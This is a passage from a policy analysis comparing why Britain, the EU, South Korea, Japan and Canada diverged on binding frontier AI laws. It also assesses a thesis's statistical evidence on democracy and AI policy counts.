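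Part of the delay could be a reaction to Washington. Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*, suspects that American caution discouraged other countries from regulating, most visibly Britain. This is a law firm's conjecture, though it fits the press reports from 2025. It can't explain Britain's earlier restraint, because Sunak said in October 2023 that Britain would not "rush to regulate", just days before President Biden ordered developers to report on their largest models.

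Institutions explain more, but the number of actors who can veto a proposal seems to matter less than who can keep it from being dropped. The British government had a large majority from July 2024 and could have passed a frontier bill quickly, but such a bill depends on ministers, who can let a promise lapse without a vote. The EU produced the stricter law even though it needed agreement between its Parliament and national governments. Once the Commission had proposed the AI Act, Parliament could add to it and reluctant governments had to bargain.

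Brexit is the most certain cause of the difference between Britain's rules and the EU's. If Britain had stayed in the EU, the AI Act would apply there whatever its own government preferred, as it does in Germany. But Brexit doesn't explain why Britain hasn't written its own law since. Concern for growth and fear of American disapproval are both plausible reasons, and the public record doesn't show how much each mattered.

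### South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan are more like each other than Britain and the EU are. Both are wealthy democracies with American security guarantees, large electronics industries and no frontier developer. But in December 2024, within days of each other, they chose different approaches to regulating AI.

On 26 December, South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1. The Act merged 19 bills. An earlier version had lapsed in May, when the previous Assembly's term ended. The Act supports research, data centres and training data, but also requires developers of the largest models to assess and manage risks.

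In the same week, a Japanese government panel published a draft report that favoured existing laws and voluntary action. In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, which set up a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national AI plan. Under the Act, officials can investigate uses of AI that violate people's rights and advise companies, but can't fine them.

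Japan had considered stricter, binding rules for frontier AI. In February 2024, ten months before South Korea passed its law, a project team in Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party outlined a law with duties and penalties for developers of designated foundation models.

| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Mostly the same foreign models; a national scandal over sexual deepfakes in 2024 | Mostly the same foreign models; no comparable scandal |
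| Industry position | Strong in memory chips; Naver and LG build models below the frontier | Strong in chipmaking equipment; NTT, SoftBank and others build models below the frontier |
| Alliances | US ally with large chip sales to China | US ally with large equipment sales to China |
| Institutions | Legislators introduce most bills; the opposition controlled the Assembly in 2024 | The cabinet drafts most bills that pass; ministries rely heavily on guidance |
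| Outcome | Binding duties with low fines | Statute without penalties for companies |

The countries' alliances and industries are too similar to explain much of the difference in their rules. Tran describes South Korea as delaying commitments to keep its options open between the United States and China. By that account, South Korea should have been slow to legislate, but it was one of the first countries to pass a general AI law. Tran suggests that the law strengthens South Korea's autonomy and its credibility in international forums. If both delay and early action count as good strategy for a country in this position, the theory doesn't predict which one it will choose.

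CERRE attributes the caution of middle powers to their weak position relative to foreign developers, but South Korea is in that position as much as Japan is. It also says these countries have typically passed no new AI-specific legislation, but Japan, one of its examples, has passed such a law.

South Korea's deepfake scandal is the clearest example of a difference in exposure between countries. In the summer of 2024, South Koreans learned that large numbers of people were sharing fake sexual images of women and girls, often made from photographs of classmates. The National Assembly responded in September with tougher criminal penalties. The scandal may also have added support for the AI Basic Act's labelling duties. But it does little to explain duties on models trained with 10^26 operations, because far smaller models can make such images.

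The two governments' priorities look similar. Each wanted its country to become a leading AI power, and each law promotes the industry. But the evidence for these aims comes from the policies themselves, so it shows at most that countries with similar stated aims can set different penalties.

South Korea copied some of its law's wording from abroad. Its compute threshold matches the one in Biden's executive order, and its category of "high-impact" AI resembles the EU's "high-risk" one. But Japan's officials had access to the same texts, so access alone doesn't explain why the two countries' laws differ. Donald Trump's election in November 2024 might have encouraged Japan to choose a lighter law, but South Korea's legislature also voted after the election.

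That leaves institutions as the best of the four explanations. Japanese ministries can often get companies to comply through guidance, so penalties may have seemed unnecessary. The cabinet also drafted Japan's bill after consulting a panel, whereas South Korean legislators combined bills from many members. A merged bill may be more likely to keep both the promotion measures and the duties, because each has supporters. This explanation is inferred from how the two systems usually work, and the party team's proposal shows that Japanese institutions didn't rule out a binding law.

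Countries' rules also differ less than "binding" and "voluntary" suggest. Before South Korea's Act took effect in January 2026, the government said it would hold off on fines for at least a year. During that time, officials could issue an order to a developer that neglected its risk duties, but not fine it. In practice, this is fairly close to Japan's guidance.

### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada drafted and began revising a binding AI law but did not pass it. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill that would also have rewritten privacy law. The Act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, and companies could have been fined up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue or 25 million Canadian dollars, whichever was higher, for the most serious offences. In late 2023 the government proposed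 amendments to cover general-purpose AI.

Canada faced much the same pressures as the jurisdictions that legislated. Several of the researchers who warned most prominently about AI had trained or worked at its universities, and it had set up its own safety institute. Its main model developer, Cohere, is in a similar position to France's Mistral. Schwab and colleagues treat both as boundary cases that train general-purpose models but whose estimated compute is below the frontier.

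The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament's session ended. The immediate cause had nothing to do with AI, but the bill had already spent more than two years in Parliament. Critics objected that it left too much for later regulations to define, and the link with privacy law gave its opponents more to dispute. The government also lacked a majority, so it couldn't force the bill through committee.

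South Korea's earlier bill had also lapsed, and legislators passed a new one seven months later. Canada's next government, by contrast, took office in 2025 and did not bring the Act back. Its AI minister said he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on adoption and economic growth. Canada was also in a trade dispute with the Trump administration at the time. Growth and American pressure are thus rival explanations in Canada too, and the timing fits both.

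### Why the countries without laws matter

A failed first bill does not reliably lead to a successful second one. California and South Korea passed frontier laws after earlier bills failed, but Canada and Utah also had failed bills, and neither had a frontier law by late 2026. Having an AI safety institute does not reliably lead to a law either. South Korea has an institute, and the EU's AI Office does similar work, but Britain, Japan and Canada have institutes and no frontier law.

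Leaving out the countries that didn't legislate can also hide a cause completely. If fear of losing investment always stopped a bill, a study of only the countries with laws would find no sign that this fear mattered, even though it would be the main reason the others had none.

Comparing countries at the same stage of the legislative process helps explain why their rules diverge. Britain promised a bill and never introduced one, Canada introduced one and let it lapse, and California's governor vetoed one and later signed another. A dataset that records only whether a country has a statute would treat Britain and Canada as identical, although different decisions stopped their bills.

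### Can statistics settle it?

With enough countries, a statistical test could hold several differences constant at once. McIlvaney (2025) tried this in an undergraduate thesis at McMaster University, *Exploring National Artificial Intelligence Policy Trajectories Through Democracy*, using 2,010 AI policies from 69 countries between 2016 and 2023. The policies come from an OECD database that sorts them into four types. The thesis tests whether a country's electoral democracy score predicts how many policies of each type it adopts in a year. The model adjusts for income, government effectiveness, the year and other differences between countries. It also includes a United Nations e-government index, which measures online public services, telecommunications and education.

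The table shows *p*-values, the chance of seeing a link at least as strong as the one in the data if no link existed. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05.

| Type of policy | Number | Democracy (*p*) | E-government (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as national strategies | 767 | 0.6 | 0.003 |
| Enablers, such as training and data access | 526 | 0.2 | below 0.001 |
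| Guidance and regulation | 372 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| Financial support | 345 | 0.2 | 0.026 |

Democracy was not statistically significant for any type. McIlvaney had expected democracies to adopt more guidance and regulation, but the estimate was in the opposite direction and highly uncertain. The data are compatible with no effect, but also with fairly large effects in either direction. McIlvaney calls the results inconclusive and attributes this to the small sample.

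The e-government index was a better predictor, and McIlvaney suggests that digital capacity may predict AI policy better than democracy does. The evidence for the index was weakest for guidance and regulation, the type of policy closest to frontier rules. A country that scored 0.1 higher on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, would adopt an estimated 58 per cent more policies of this type (the coefficient is 4.6 on a logarithmic scale, and *e*^0.46 ≈ 1.58). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 8 per cent fewer to 172 per cent more.

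Even a significant result would be weak evidence about frontier rules. The thesis counts policies, so a scholarship scheme for doctoral students has the same weight as a national strategy. Officials in each country choose which policies to report and how to classify them, and governments with good digital services may report more of their policies. McIlvaney also had to exclude the EU as a body because it has no democracy score. The data end before the EU adopted its AI Act and before South Korea and California passed their laws.

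Newer data would help only partly, because so few jurisdictions have frontier laws. Of the ten jurisdictions compared earlier, five have laws that bind frontier developers. Suppose a researcher examines a condition that exactly five of the ten have, such as a particular voting system. Even if the condition had nothing to do with legislation, there would be about a 10 per cent chance (26 of 252 possible arrangements) that at least four of the five jurisdictions with laws had it. A researcher who tried 20 such conditions, each independent of the others, would have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one that matched this closely.

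Even these ten aren't independent cases. New York took its definition from California, and both states are subject to the same federal politics. Counting the EU's 27 members separately would make the sample look much larger without adding any decisions to explain, because they share one AI Act.

The rules being compared also change quickly. According to CERRE, Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, delayed it, and removed its risk-management and impact-assessment duties in May 2026. A dataset from 2025 would count Colorado among the strict states, while one from late 2026 might not. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording the date of every change and measuring legal force separately from the number of policies.

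### How much shared drivers explain

The evidence supports different judgements for different parts of a rule.

| Outcome | How well shared drivers explain it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Poorly | Britain, Canada and Japan faced the same models as the EU and South Korea |
| Timing | Moderately | ChatGPT and the 2026 incidents brought new proposals, but some bills came earlier |
| Coverage | Moderately | Many governments turned to the largest models after 2022, though several copied the same threshold |
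| Demands | Moderately | Frontier rules contain similar duties, partly because companies had already accepted them |
| Legal force | Poorly for differences, better for changes | Institutions differ, but several governments became more cautious in 2025 |
| Enforcement | Unknown | Most of the rules are too new |
| Weakening or repeal | Moderately | Competitiveness was a common reason, but each government weakened different rules |

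Shared drivers seem to explain when governments act and what they act on better than whether their rules are binding. Britain's response to the 2026 incidents fits this pattern. Narayan said that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary", and the government began considering how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, it was considering using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, pointed out that the duty might fall only on operators of essential services, not AI developers. The incidents led the government to consider reporting rules, but an existing bill could determine who has to report.

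Schwab and colleagues' mapping of twenty jurisdictions supports the same conclusion. Their rules cover many of the same subjects but differ widely in legal force. Four in five of the bodies responsible for governing general-purpose AI received their mandates before the technology existed, and incident reports mostly go through channels built for other purposes. Duties therefore tend to fall on companies that regulators already supervised, such as banks and online platforms.

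There is evidence that shared drivers don't fully explain when countries regulate AI or what their rules cover. Shared events don't explain the timing of the first EU and Canadian bills, which came before ChatGPT, or of South Korea's law, which depended on when legislators could agree on a merged text. The governments of China and California both know what the models can do, but China's rules concentrate on content and services for the public, while California's concentrate on catastrophic harm.

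Several governments also withdrew, delayed or avoided binding AI rules in 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order, the EU withdrew its planned liability directive and proposed delaying its high-risk rules, Britain put off its bill, Canada did not revive its Act, and Japan passed a law without penalties. The change in US policy and worry about competitiveness are both plausible shared causes. But California and New York passed frontier AI laws that year, and the EU's duties on general-purpose models started on time.

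A shared driver may therefore be easier to see by comparing each country with its own past than with other countries. The caution of 2025 could explain why several governments did less than they had planned, but not why frontier developers had binding duties in the EU and none in Britain, Japan or Canada at the end of that year.
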